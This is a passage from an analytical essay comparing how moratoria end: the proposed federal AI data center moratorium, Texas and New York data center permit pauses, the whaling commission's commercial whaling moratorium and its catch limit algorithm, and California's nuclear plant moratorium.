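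Section 4 of the bill addresses the worry that other countries would pull ahead. It would require the Secretary of Commerce to block exports of AI computing hardware to any country without laws "comparable" to those the bill calls on Congress to pass. Sanders's office presents the export ban as a way to stop a global race to eliminate hundreds of millions of jobs or to build an AI that destroys the planet.

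The export ban would take effect immediately, while the United States itself still lacked the required laws, so the Secretary would have to compare foreign statutes with a list of aims. The ban could also outlast the moratorium, because the law that ended the halt on construction wouldn't have to end the limits on exports. Each foreign country would have its own exit condition, and the Secretary would presumably judge whether the country had met it. A rival that could make enough of its own chips would face little pressure to meet its condition.

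Sanders introduced the bill on March 25, and the Senate referred it that day to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version, H.R. 9442, on June 24 with nine cosponsors. In March the sponsors had said that harmful AI products threaten "the future of humanity", but *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026) replaces those words with "long-term economic and social stability". Ocasio-Cortez still spoke of "existential harm" to society, so the change may only be in presentation. But the new wording makes the bill easier to support for people who have never worried about extinction, and they might accept ending the moratorium without any test for that risk.

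### The Texas permit freeze

Texas has more working data centers than any state except Virginia, according to a Pew Research Center study cited in *Texas hits brakes on data centers — and Elon Musk's plans* (Bickerton, 2026). Its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had long courted the industry. In 2015 he signed a law that exempted large data centers from sales tax for 20 years, and in November 2025 he called the state the "epicenter of AI development". By the summer of 2026 Abbott was running for re-election, rural communities were fighting new projects, and the Democratic candidate, Gina Hinojosa, was demanding a moratorium.

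Abbott's stated reasons were local. The Office of the Texas Governor's June announcement, *Governor Abbott Directs PUC And ERCOT To Shield Texans* (2026), lists household electricity costs, water and the needs of neighborhoods. On August 3 Abbott ordered an audit of every data center that wanted to connect to the main Texas grid. The state's Public Utility Commission would conduct it with ERCOT, the grid's operator. Customers had asked to connect about 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record peak demand, and about 90% of the new requests came from data centers.

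The exit condition seemed clear. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) is subtitled "Audit Must Be Completed Before Any Data Center Project Moves Forward." Developers had to disclose their public subsidies, power and water use, owners, and measures to address noise, light and traffic. The state would refuse to connect any project that failed to comply. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Texas Imposes New Audit Requirement for Data Center Projects*, Abbott also complained that some data centers hadn't properly answered an earlier state survey on power and water.

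Abbott required answers but didn't specify which would be acceptable. His announcement set no limit on water use, noise or subsidies, so a developer who disclosed plans to use a lot of a town's water might still pass. Cobler (2026) reported in *Data center audit lacks specifics* that industry leaders welcomed the audit, while policy specialists doubted it would do much to curb data centers. In September ERCOT published its questions about the effects on communities. Weber (2026) reported in *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking* that ERCOT was also checking whether the projects were ready to build. Checking readiness helps a grid operator discard speculative requests, but it doesn't show whether a project will harm its neighbors.

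On September 21 Abbott extended the halt to environmental permits. The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality was to grant data centers no permits for air pollution or construction stormwater until ERCOT and the Texas Water Development Board had finished their reviews. Data Center Dynamics' *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit* reported that the audit was expected to end in December.

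In October, during the Texas pause, the advocacy groups Public Citizen and FracTracker Alliance found that the environmental commission's automated filing system was still approving some construction permits for data centers. The commission suspended 17 approvals, shut the system down and made applicants file on paper (Mesa, 2026, *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*). Hinojosa's campaign took this as proof that the pause was a lie (Kubitschek, 2026, *Abbott Scrambles After Data Center Pause Exposed as Lie*). A simpler explanation is that nobody had reprogrammed the system, but the state corrected the error only after outsiders found it.

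Hinojosa won the election on November 3. Two days later, ERCOT told the Public Utility Commission that it had received responses about 433 of the 465 large customers that want to connect to the grid. It planned to publish its findings on December 10, and the utility commission planned to discuss them a week later. But on November 13 Abbott's office notified the environmental commission that ERCOT had finished gathering information on how the projects might affect nearby communities. The environmental commission was issuing permits again by November 16. One of the first went to a gas-fired power plant with 35 turbines that would serve a $24 billion data center SpaceX has proposed on the Gulf Coast.

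Abbott first required a completed audit, then settled for completed questionnaires. As of December 5, ERCOT hasn't published its findings, so the public can't yet compare what the developers disclosed with what the state has approved. The September order had also named the water board, but the notice, as Mesa describes it, concerned only ERCOT's work. Although the response rate was 93%, the 32 missing responses matter because the audit was supposed to check each project, and the developers with the most to hide had the most reason not to reply.

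The timing makes it hard to believe that the evidence decided the matter. Hinojosa had predicted for months that Abbott would lift the pause right after the election, and the prediction was off by nine days. Kathryn Guerra of Public Citizen accused the environmental commission's leaders of issuing permits without sharing ERCOT's results, and the group called on the commissioners to resign. In Abbott's defense, ERCOT had collected most of what it asked for, and a governor may change a directive that no statute required. But that power made the exit condition weak, because Abbott had written the condition and could decide alone what counted as meeting it.

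Hinojosa has promised a different condition for ending a moratorium. She would halt new approvals until the legislature passes "real protections". The laws she wants would require licensed union labor, forbid nondisclosure agreements, end subsidies, give communities a say in where data centers go, and make developers show that households won't pay more for power or water. These demands are close to the last part of Sanders's list. They leave out everything about AI products, jobs lost to AI and the future of humanity, which a state legislature would struggle to address.

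The legislature convenes on January 12, 2027, and Hinojosa takes office a week later. One of her demands, repealing the tax exemption, already has support in both parties. Its 23 backers in the state Senate include the Republican who chairs the finance committee. But bills that pass in the spring generally wouldn't take effect until September 1. If Hinojosa lifts the moratorium as soon as the laws pass, developers could spend the summer obtaining permits under the old rules. If the legislature passes only the tax repeal, she will have to decide whether one protection out of five is enough. Since Texas legislators normally meet only every other year, waiting for the rest could require a special session or take until 2029.

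### New York's pause without a deadline

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62 on July 14, 2026, creating the first statewide moratorium on large data centers. Under the order, the state's Department of Environmental Conservation must hold certain permit applications from data centers that can use 50 megawatts or more. In May, projects with nearly 12 gigawatts of demand were waiting to connect to the state's grid, and more than 8 gigawatts of that had joined the queue in 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026).

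New York's order pausing new hyperscale data centers has no expiry date, although people commonly describe it as a one-year moratorium. Newsday called it a "one-year pause", and Thompson Hine's *New York Hits Pause on Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) told the law firm's clients that it would last up to a year. The pause ends when the Department of Public Service completes a statewide environmental study, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) points out that the order sets no deadline for the study. The year is the governor's office's estimate of how long the study could take, according to MeriTalk SLG's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year*. If the study takes 18 months, the pause will last that long too, unless Hochul changes the order.

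The study must cover energy demand, water use and quality, air quality, noise and the effects on disadvantaged communities, and the public must have a chance to comment. This is purely a process condition, because the completed study would end the pause however much harm it found. Officials could still turn down individual projects under ordinary permit law, but the order doesn't require them to fix the problems the study identifies before they resume processing applications.

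Hochul ordered other work in the meantime. Within 60 days, the state's economic development agency was to publish a framework to help towns bargain with developers over local hiring, wages and investment, and the Department of Public Service was to form a working group on grid connections. The department must also hold a technical conference by December 31 and publish a white paper on large electricity users by February 12, 2027. It is considering a fund into which data centers would pay in advance for grid improvements, so that other customers don't bear the cost if a developer cancels a project. Hochul wants data centers to generate their own power or pay extra for using the grid.

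Hochul has said that progress shouldn't come with higher utility bills, depleted water or noise. Yet none of these rules and deadlines determines when the pause ends. The Department of Environmental Conservation has 12 months to report on whether the state needs new rules on water. If the Department of Public Service finished its study in the spring, permitting could resume before officials had decided what to do about water. Hochul could prevent that by also requiring the rules to be completed before the pause ends. Developers would presumably object, since they would have to wait for several agencies instead of one.

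The order doesn't affect local permits or applications that the state had already judged complete. A 60-megawatt data center that needs only a town's approval could go ahead.

Both houses of New York's legislature had already passed a broader measure, the Responsible Data Center Development Act, on June 4, with the Assembly voting 102 to 39 (Best Law Firms, *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*, 2026). It would bar the same department for one year from issuing permits for new data centers of 20 megawatts or more, except for projects already under construction (Greenberg Traurig, *New York Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium; Bill Awaits Governor's Approval*). It would also create separate electricity rates for data centers, set renewable energy and labor requirements, and make large data centers pay for programs in the communities that host them.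 As of December 2, the bill was on its way to Governor Hochul, who had not yet signed it, and lawmakers considered the executive order too weak (Dalban, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*, 2026).

The bill is stronger than the order in most respects, but its moratorium has a fixed length, unlike the order's. The bill's supporters can accept the one-year limit because the rates and labor rules would stay in force afterward. Under the order, developers might wait longer and then face few new rules. This suggests that a moratorium's length is a poor indicator of how much it protects people.

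### Towns, counties and the ballot

Local governments kept adopting moratoria through 2026. The board of Loudoun County, Virginia, voted in September to pause new data center applications, as Data Center Dynamics reported. States were more cautious. Governor Janet Mills of Maine vetoed an 18-month moratorium in April, and legislators had introduced proposals in at least a dozen more states by June, according to *New York Assembly Approves One Year Pause on Large Data Centers* (Casper, 2026).

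Voters in 10 states also decided 41 local measures about data centers in the November election. Every result except the one in Harwood, North Dakota, favored restrictions or went against development, according to a Ballotpedia count that Mesa cites. In Georgia, Keisha Lance Bottoms won the governor's race after campaigning for a statewide pause.

These votes are the closest thing in the American data center dispute to the "public buy-in" that the superintelligence statement requires. The voters would live beside the buildings, and the results were far clearer than those of most polls. But measures tend to reach the ballot in places where opponents have organized, so 40 out of 41 overstates national opposition. A Gallup survey in March, which found that 7 in 10 Americans opposed an AI data center in their area, is probably a better guide.

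In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their choice of a candidate for Congress. The question combined the two subjects, so it is hard to tell which harm voters had in mind. The figure includes people worried about their jobs and people worried about their well water. A developer trying to win over a hostile town would need to know residents' specific concerns, because cheaper electricity might satisfy those worried about their bills but not those who expect AI to take their jobs.

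### Three exits compared

The federal bill, the Texas freeze and the New York order all depend on someone completing a step, but they give the decision to different people. The table includes the two measures that may replace or supplement the state ones.

| Measure | What it stops | What ends it | Who controls the exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 4214 | Building and upgrading AI data centers | Laws on AI products, workers and data centers, one of which ends the halt | Congress, with the president's signature or over a veto |
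| Abbott's permit freeze | Texas environmental permits | A completed audit on paper, completed information gathering in practice | The governor |
| Hinojosa's planned moratorium | New Texas approvals | "Real protections" in state law | The legislature and the governor |
| Executive Order 62 | Some New York environmental permits, from 50 megawatts | A final environmental study and findings | The Department of Public Service, unless the governor changes the order |
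| New York legislature's bill | New York environmental permits, from 20 megawatts | One year | Nobody, because it ends by itself |

None of these measures requires proof that bills have stopped rising, that wells are full or that AI has become safer. The federal moratorium would be the hardest to lift because that would take an act of Congress, whereas Abbott's freeze ended after 53 days with a notice from the governor's office. New York's falls between the two. Its public hearing and written findings would at least make it awkward for Hochul to announce that the study was over with only the questionnaires returned.

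The measures also differ in who must produce the evidence. In Texas, developers had to describe their own projects or lose their connection to the grid. This makes sense on Hay and Spier's reasoning, since a developer can report its planned water use far more easily than a town can estimate it. The threat seems to have worked, given that some data centers had failed to comply with the earlier survey. In New York, the state must do the study, so developers bear the cost of the delay but can't shorten it. Hinojosa would again put the burden on developers, but would require them to prove that households won't pay more, whereas Abbott asked them only to describe their plans.

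Developers object most to the uncertainty. Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm that advises them, asks whether Hochul had the authority to suspend permits and whether companies that had already invested heavily have a right to continue. It also warns that the state might treat two similar projects differently because one had finished its paperwork by July 14. These are fair complaints about a halt with no deadline, though an expiry date would answer much of the worry about delay without giving up the study. In Texas, the main trade group, the Data Center Coalition, responded to Hinojosa's plan by saying its members would keep building, according to The Dispute Index's *Hinojosa's pause on new Texas data center approvals* (2026).

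Supporters of a moratorium think companies are pushing the costs of data centers onto everyone else. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, points out that one in four New Yorkers already can't afford their energy bills, and it wants data centers to pay for their own power. NY Renews (2026), a coalition that campaigned for the legislature's bill, blames data centers for using fresh water, polluting the air, raising bills and threatening jobs. A strict electricity tariff could satisfy Earthjustice on costs, but the group also opposes new fossil-fuel plants, and a tariff wouldn't protect the jobs that concern NY Renews. Even some environmental groups would therefore still have reasons to keep the moratorium if the billing problem were solved.

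Lifting a halt early can also hurt the industry. Analysts at the investment firm TD Cowen expected Abbott's late permits to harden Democrats' demands and make a quick deal between Hinojosa and the developers less likely. Developers who rushed to seek permits when the office reopened may therefore have helped bring on a longer moratorium in January.

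## The commercial whaling moratorium since 1982

The International Whaling Commission (IWC), whose member governments regulate whaling under a treaty signed in 1946, halted commercial whaling partly because nobody could work out how many whales it was safe to kill. Scientists later found a way to work it out, but the IWC kept the moratorium. This is nearly the reverse of what happened in Texas, where Governor Abbott lifted a moratorium before the public had seen the evidence he had asked for.

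### The vote and the text

In 1972, a UN conference in Stockholm called for a ten-year moratorium on commercial whaling. But changing the Schedule, which contains the International Whaling Commission's binding rules, takes three quarters of the votes. Through the 1970s the Commission had about 20 members, and the 8 to 10 that followed Japan could block any change. Another 18 countries joined between 1980 and 1982, most of them in favor of protecting whales. On July 23, 1982, in Brighton, England, the members voted 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, to adopt a moratorium proposed by the Seychelles. That was 78% support, since abstentions don't count. Brazil, Iceland, Japan, Norway, Peru, South Korea and the Soviet Union voted no, according to a staff report in the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Review of the 34th International Whaling Commission Meeting* (1982).

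The proposal became paragraph 10(e) of the Schedule. The IWC's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention* sets commercial catch limits for all whale stocks at zero, starting with the 1985/86 season on the high seas and the 1986 season along the coasts. The Commission was to keep the rule under review, "based upon the best scientific advice". By 1990 at the latest, it was also to make a "comprehensive assessment" of the halt's effects on whale stocks and "consider" changing the rule and setting other limits.

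IWMC, a group that supports whaling, reads this as an instruction to set limits above zero by 1990. That overstates it, because a duty to "consider" doesn't require a particular result. The paragraph sets a deadline for the assessment but no stock size at which whaling must resume. If the members can't agree, the limit stays at zero. During the Brighton meeting, the Netherlands withdrew an amendment that would have ended the halt after ten years. Under that amendment, opponents of whaling would presumably have needed a second three-quarters vote in the 1990s to keep the halt in place.

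The Seychelles had chosen zero catch limits over a declared moratorium for tactical reasons. The congressional staff thought this wording moved the burden of proof to the whalers, who would need a three-quarters majority for each stock they wanted to hunt. The proposal is a moratorium in the sense used here because its text provides for a review, although St. Lucia's delegate told the meeting that it was not one.

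The treaty also lets a government exempt itself from a new rule by objecting within 90 days, and Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union all objected to the moratorium. Supporters had tried to prevent objections by letting the next year's catch limits stay close to the current ones, but they got no promise in return. Japan stopped commercial whaling in 1988, while Norway resumed it in 1993, according to Animal People's *Whales for missiles* (1994).

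### Three reasons behind one vote

Some of the 25 governments worried that particular stocks would run out. France pointed out that Spain had found only 146 fin whales of legal size that year, against a quota of 210, and had filled its quota the year before by illegally taking 77 undersized ones. The deputy US commissioner, Thomas Garrett, feared that whalers would nearly wipe out these whales, as they had the fin whales of the Antarctic and the North Pacific in the 1950s and 1960s.

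Others thought the population data were too poor to justify any catch limit, even for plentiful whales. Most of the Commission's Scientific Committee had concluded that Peru's estimate of its Bryde's whales was two to six times too high. The Seychelles' commissioner complained that some countries had withheld data from the committee or falsified them. The Seychelles conceded that Southern Hemisphere minke whales were in no danger of extinction, but wanted a much lower catch because estimates of their number varied so widely.

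A third group objected to the killing itself. Antigua and Barbuda's delegate dismissed Japan's "numbers game" and called the humane aspect "the overriding concern". St. Lucia's delegate compared killing sperm whales to "casting Rodin statues into dinner plates".

These reasons imply different rules for lifting the moratorium. If the problem is depletion, the Commission should lift it in part, reopening the hunt for each stock as that stock recovers. If the problem is uncertainty, the Commission should lift it once scientists have a reliable method. If killing whales is wrong, the Commission should never lift it. Paragraph 10(e) mentions whale stocks and scientific advice but not cruelty, so governments with a moral objection voted for a text that gave them no explicit ground for keeping the moratorium once the scientists were satisfied.

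Japan and Norway replied that the treaty required decisions to be based on scientific findings, and that the Scientific Committee hadn't recommended a general halt. Japan's commissioner, Kunio Yonezawa, also asked why Alaskan Eskimos could keep hunting bowhead whales, of which fewer than 4,000 remained, when there were hundreds of thousands of minkes. The Americans answered that the Eskimos hunted for food and culture, not for profit, which is a reasonable distinction but is unrelated to how many whales are left.

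### From past catches and surveys to a catch limit

To deal with the uncertainty, the scientists developed the Revised Management Procedure, a set of rules for calculating a catch limit from data about a stock of baleen whales (filter-feeding whales, such as minkes and fin whales). Hammond and Donovan say it took eight years to develop. Its core, the catch limit algorithm, uses only the number of whales caught in each past year, survey estimates of how many are alive, and the uncertainty in those estimates. *Updated documentation of a Fortran 77 subroutine implementing the catch limit algorithm* (Huseby and Aldrin, 2006) sets out the calculation.

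It starts with a simple model of how a whale population changes:

next year's stock = P − C + 1.4184 × μ × P × (1 − (P/K)²)

Here P is the number of whales this year, C is the catch, K is the number before whaling began, and μ (mu) is the stock's productivity. The last term is natural growth, which slows as the population nears its original size and stops when it gets there.

The algorithm then compares the present stock with the original one. If the ratio P/K is 0.54 or less, the catch limit is zero. Above that level, it is:

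catch limit = 3 × μ × (P/K − 0.54) × P

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a stock has fallen from 10,000 whales to 7,400, or 74% of its original size, and that μ is 0.02. The limit is 3 × 0.02 × 0.20 × 7,400, or about 89 whales a year. In the model, natural growth is about 95 whales a year, so the stock would keep growing slightly.

Now suppose whalers had secretly killed thousands more whales in the past, so the original stock was really about 12,300. The same 7,400 survivors are then only 60% of it, and the catch limit falls to about 27. Hidden catches can therefore make a stock look healthier than it is and raise the limit.

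In practice nobody knows the productivity or the original size, so the algorithm tries productivity values from 0 to 0.05 and stock sizes from 0% to 100% of the original. It also allows for biased surveys, including ones that count two thirds too many whales. It calculates a catch limit for every combination and gives more weight to the combinations that fit the surveys better. It is designed to reduce the influence of the surveys, so that one high count can't raise the limit very far.

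The result is a spread of possible limits, and the algorithm picks one slightly below the middle, with about 41% of the weight beneath it. If there is a 45% chance that the stock is at or below the 54% floor, the limit is zero, even though the stock is more likely than not above the floor. A government that supplied no surveys would also get zero, because 54% of the range the algorithm starts from lies at or below the floor. The calculation therefore puts the burden of proof on whalers, who have to pay for good surveys if they want a quota.

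The committee tested the algorithm on simulated whales because nobody could test a century of whaling on real ones. In a simulation, scientists know the true size of the stock. They can feed the algorithm faulty surveys and false catch records, apply its quotas for 100 simulated years, and see how many whales are left. Hammond and Donovan describe extensive trials with errors in the catch data, the abundance estimates and the assumptions about how whale populations grow.

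The scientists could also adjust how cautious the algorithm was. Aldrin, Huseby and Schweder (2006) describe three settings, which after 100 years would typically leave a slow-growing stock at 60%, 66% or 72% of the number its environment could support. All three leave a large population, and the lower two allow larger catches. Choosing among them means weighing whale meat against the number of whales left, which simulations can't settle.

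### The scientists deliver

The promised 1990 deadline passed with the zero catch limits still in place. In 1991 the Scientific Committee chose its algorithm, based on a design by the scientist Justin Cooke. The Commission accepted a draft in 1992 and listed further steps. In 1993 the committee unanimously recommended the finished procedure, but the Commission declined to adopt it at its Kyoto meeting that May.

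The committee's chairman, Philip Hammond of Britain's Marine Mammal Research Unit, resigned. In a letter quoted in The Independent's *Head of whaling body quits over 'political move'*, he asked what the point of a scientific committee was if governments treated its unanimous advice on a central question "with contempt". He stressed that the Commission could adopt the procedure without ending the moratorium, and that it still had to debate humane killing and international observers. His complaint is hard to dismiss because he was asking governments only to accept an answer to the question they had put to him.

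A reader replied in The Independent (*Politics and science in the whaling debate*), asking whether Hammond expected a minority of whaling nations to run the Commission and arguing that nobody outside the committee had confirmed its simulations. American reviewers soon did some of that checking. A panel that met in October 1993 found the algorithm "robust and conservative" in the trials so far and thought it safe to use for a short period, but wanted a wider range of trials before fully trusting it. The National Marine Fisheries Service's preliminary view, in *Whaling* (1994), was that the Commission could reasonably adopt the procedure in principle but should not calculate quotas until scientists had run the extra trials.

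In 1994 the Commission accepted that the procedure completed the "main scientific component" of a system for managing whaling. According to the IWC's *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (1994), the Scientific Committee was satisfied that it had dealt with the concerns arising from the American review. The same resolution barred anyone from using the procedure until the whole system was in the Schedule. Animal People thought the Commission might be less than a year from ending the moratorium.

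### Inspectors, observers and the failed talks

The whole system, called the Revised Management Scheme, combined the scientists' procedure with rules to make whalers obey it. The 1994 resolution called for inspectors and observers who could catch under-reporting, more international cooperation on surveys, and arrangements to keep total catches within the limits. The Commission had just learned that the Soviet Union had concealed large catches, including substantial numbers of blue, humpback and right whales. Such concealment breaks the rules and also distorts the scientists' calculation, as the example of the 7,400 whales shows.

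Even honest surveys caused disputes. According to a British government statement in Hansard (1995), in 1994 some members doubted Norway's estimate of the number of minke whales in the northeast Atlantic, although the Scientific Committee had endorsed it as the best available.

Hansard (1993), the record of debates in Parliament, records that the agriculture minister, John Gummer, told MPs after Kyoto that three criteria had to be met before Britain would even discuss a return to whaling, and that none had been. Gummer evidently meant healthy stocks, enforceable rules, and a much more humane way of killing whales. This was an all-conditions rule, and the scientists' procedure could satisfy only part of it.

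Other MPs opposed ever lifting the moratorium. The Labour MP Glenda Jackson thought that killing whales humanely was a contradiction in terms and called for a permanent, total ban. Gummer answered that the Commission existed "to manage whaling, not to abolish it", and that Britain could hardly tell Norway to honor the treaty while rejecting its purpose. Both supported the moratorium, but only Gummer might in time have accepted lifting it if there were better harpoons and honest inspectors.

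Talks on the scheme continued for more than a decade. In 1998 the members agreed that a catch limit should cover all the deaths people cause, including whales that drown in fishing nets or collide with ships (IWC, Resolution 1998-2). If nets and ships killed 20 whales from the stock with a limit of 89, whalers could take only 69. The rule makes biological sense because every death reduces the stock, whatever the cause, but it also gave the negotiators more to agree on. The Japan Times' *IWC delegates narrow differences on whaling* (2000) reported some progress on the text after 13 years with almost none.

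The following year the Commission's chair withdrew a vote on the scheme. Greenpeace welcomed this in *Revised Management Scheme vote withdrawn* (2001) because the scheme "would have led to the resumption of commercial whaling". It also cited pollution and climate change, and argued that history showed commercial whaling "cannot be managed". Anyone who believes that has no reason to help design a management scheme except to delay it.

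A later chair proposed a package that met much of the demand for enforcement. Commercial whaling would at first be limited to national waters. The package included national inspectors, international observers and a committee to review compliance. Governments would also keep DNA registers and sample the meat on sale, with international oversight (IWC, report on the management scheme). Officials can use such a register to check whether meat in a shop came from a reported whale. But the members still couldn't agree. Black (2005), in *Reform likely on whaling process*, described that year's meeting in Ulsan, South Korea, as ending in "the usual impasse".

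The chair tried again in 2010 with a wider compromise. According to the IWC (2010), negotiators found it particularly difficult to agree on how many whales each country could catch and whether countries could trade the meat. They also disagreed about what to do where scientists had no advice from an established procedure. That attempt failed too, and the zero catch limits remained.

### Florianópolis, Japan's departure and Hobart

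In September 2018, at Florianópolis in Brazil, Japan proposed a way to resume commercial whaling. The Commission's members rejected it and adopted the Florianópolis Declaration, which made whale conservation the Commission's purpose. The declaration's supporters wanted to protect whales permanently and let every population recover to its size before industrial whaling. According to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, the declaration passed by 40 votes to 27, isn't binding, and still permits limited hunts by indigenous communities.

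A return to the original level is a far stricter aim than the scientists' most cautious setting, which was 72% of that level. No commercial quota could meet this aim for long, because steady hunting keeps a population below the size it would otherwise reach. The declaration therefore openly treated the end of commercial whaling as permanent, which the 1982 text had not done.

The opponents of whaling could pass a declaration with a simple majority, but their 40 votes were 60% of those cast. If everyone had voted the same way on a change to the Schedule, the opponents could not have made paragraph 10(e) a permanent ban. The whaling side was much further from having the votes to repeal it.

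Japan left the Commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. It sets its catch limits with a version of the scientists' procedure, which the Commission accepted in 1994 but has never put into effect. Norway, whose 1982 objection to the moratorium leaves it free to hunt, uses the algorithm for its minke whales, according to Aldrin and colleagues.

Antigua and Barbuda took over Japan's campaign inside the Commission, with resolutions in 2022, 2024 and 2026 (Gilkes, *Whose Whales?*, 2026). In 1982 the country had called the humane aspect the overriding concern. Its representatives have since defended keeping whaling open for discussion and acknowledged their long relationship with Japan. But in a June 2026 survey, about two thirds of Antiguans and Barbudans opposed commercial whaling.

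The Commission last met in Hobart, Australia, from September 27 to October 2, 2026. A draft by Antigua and Barbuda, co-sponsored by Palau, St. Kitts and Nevis, Togo and St. Lucia, called for talks on the "sustainable use of whale resources" and laid out a path back to commercial whaling. Grenada, which hadn't sponsored the draft, withdrew it on the last day (Alberts, *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*, 2026). Members had dropped a similar proposal in Lima in 2024 (The Tico Times, *Global Whaling Ban Stays in Place After IWC Meeting*, 2024). The moratorium therefore remains intact after 40 years in force, but its defenders again failed to win the majority needed to create a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic (Rhein-Zeitung, *«Bittere Bilanz» in Hobart*, 2026).

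### Did the Commission move the goal?

Whalers have a good case that the conditions for lifting the moratorium changed after it was adopted. In 1982 their opponents argued that the science was too weak to set safe catches, and they promised a review based on scientific advice in the text they adopted. Scientists then developed a method for setting quotas that is so cautious it gives a quota of zero when the data are missing. Governments accepted the method, then also asked for observers, DNA registers and a count of ship strikes.

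Britain's change of position is the best evidence for this view. Gummer gave Parliament conditions that whalers could try to meet. But the UK Government's later policy paper, *The International Whaling Commission*, opposes all whaling except limited subsistence hunts by aboriginal peoples. A whaling nation that had improved its harpoons and record-keeping in the meantime would still have faced Britain's opposition.

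The demand for inspection doesn't deserve the same criticism. The Seychelles had complained of falsified data in the speech that introduced the 1982 proposal, so inspection was hardly an afterthought, and the Soviet revelations showed that the suspicion was justified. A catch limit protects whales only if somebody counts the catch, and governments that knew one large fleet had lied for years had good reason to want independent observers before they lifted the moratorium. They had less reason to keep rejecting packages once observers were offered, though honest negotiators could still disagree about who should pay for them or how many were enough.

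The moral objection is harder to judge. Governments answer to voters, and voters in many countries came to see whales as animals that people shouldn't kill for profit. Paragraph 10(e) doesn't forbid governments to vote on that ground, and some delegates had voiced it in Brighton. It would be strange if a treaty from 1946 obliged people to keep the values of that time. But governments with a moral objection could have said plainly that no survey or inspector would change their vote. Several instead kept negotiating over a scheme they didn't want, which took up years of the scientists' time and gave Japan a reasonable grievance.

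They had a motive for staying vague, which Gummer came close to admitting. A Commission that openly abandoned whaling would have trouble keeping whaling countries as members. Japan stayed for 36 years after the Brighton vote, through the stalled talks, and announced its departure within months of the Florianópolis Declaration. As a non-member, it doesn't have to accept any observers the Commission might agree on.

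## California's moratorium on new nuclear plants

In 1976 California stopped approving new nuclear power plants until the country had a way to dispose of their most dangerous waste. Fifty years later the moratorium still stands. The whaling commission's scientists did the work their moratorium called for, but nobody has done the work California's calls for. That work is the US government's responsibility, and the moratorium gives the state no way to make the government do it.

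### The law and its supporters

The nuclear industry had expected to reprocess used fuel by chemically separating the plutonium and uranium for reuse, so nobody developed a way to store spent fuel permanently. As Tarlock recounts in *California Need Not Go Nuclear* (1983), the United States put off reprocessing indefinitely in 1974 for fear that the plutonium would end up in weapons. Spent fuel then piled up beside the reactors in pools designed for temporary storage.

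Proposition 15, on California's June 1976 ballot, would have barred new nuclear plants unless someone found a permanent way to dispose of nuclear waste. Shortly before the vote, the legislature passed three milder amendments to the state's power plant law, hoping to make the initiative less appealing. Voters rejected Proposition 15, and the amendments took effect.

Under the most important law in the moratorium, California can't permit a nuclear fission plant until its energy commission finds that there is a "demonstrated technology or means for the disposal of high-level nuclear waste" and that the responsible federal agency has approved it, according to the text on LegalFix. The law exempts four units at the Diablo Canyon and San Onofre plants. The commission must report its finding to the legislature, which then has 100 legislative days to nullify it. If the commission repeats its finding,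 the legislature gets another 100 days. The law therefore combines an outcome condition (the technology must exist), a process condition (federal approval and a report) and a legislative veto.

Another amendment concerns reprocessing and temporary storage. It requires the commission to keep processing applications but bars it from granting a certificate, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Public Resources Code*. The third amendment required a study of building reactors underground.

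The moratorium's wording leaves some doubt about how much the federal government must do to end it. The California Energy Commission's *Nuclear Power Reactors in California* (2020) describes the moratorium as lasting until the federal government "implements a solution". The statute requires a demonstrated and approved technology, which might exist decades before a repository accepts its first shipment. The commission would have to decide whether an approved technology was enough or whether it also had to be in use.

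Supporters had at least three motives. Some feared that stored waste would leak and harm people. Others worried that reactors would run out of storage space and shut down, leaving customers to pay for idle plants. Many also distrusted federal regulators. Until 1974 a single federal agency had both promoted nuclear power and regulated it, and Tarlock notes that many people worried its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, still didn't take safety seriously enough.

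The condition for lifting the moratorium covers only the waste. A repository in another state would not reassure Californians who fear a meltdown, and those who distrust federal regulators would have to accept the regulators' approval as the trigger. The legislature's veto gives both groups a last chance to object.

Tarlock reads the amendments as shifting to the federal government the burden of proving that waste disposal is safe. This is an odd place to put it, because a burden of proof prompts people to produce evidence only if they lose something by failing, and under the California law the utilities lose if the federal government fails.

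### Pacific Gas and Electric goes to court

California's two largest private utilities, one of them Pacific Gas and Electric, challenged the law. They argued mainly that the federal Atomic Energy Act preempts it, meaning that federal law displaces state law on the same subject. The act reserves the regulation of radiation safety to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. States still decide, as they traditionally have, whether they need more power, what kinds of plants to license, how to use land and what customers pay.

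In April 1983 the US Supreme Court unanimously upheld the moratorium. Justice Byron White wrote that a state halt "grounded in safety concerns" would be void, as the utilities argued, so the law could survive only if it had another purpose. He found one in a report by the legislative committee behind the bill. The committee had warned that without an approved disposal method, waste would "clog" the fuel cycle, causing unpredictably high costs or reactor shutdowns. White also thought it significant that the moratorium depends on whether a disposal method exists, not on whether it is adequate.

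The utilities also argued that the law conflicted with federal rules on storing waste. White replied that a utility could obey both, because the federal rules don't oblige anyone to build a reactor. Finally, the utilities argued that the law frustrated Congress's aim of promoting nuclear power. White accepted that this was a primary aim of the act, but not that Congress wanted it achieved "at all costs".

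Tarlock approved of the result but called the reasoning a fiction, since economic and safety concerns about nuclear waste are really the same. Justices Harry Blackmun and John Paul Stevens thought a state could refuse new reactors for safety reasons as well as economic ones, because Congress had never required states to "go nuclear".

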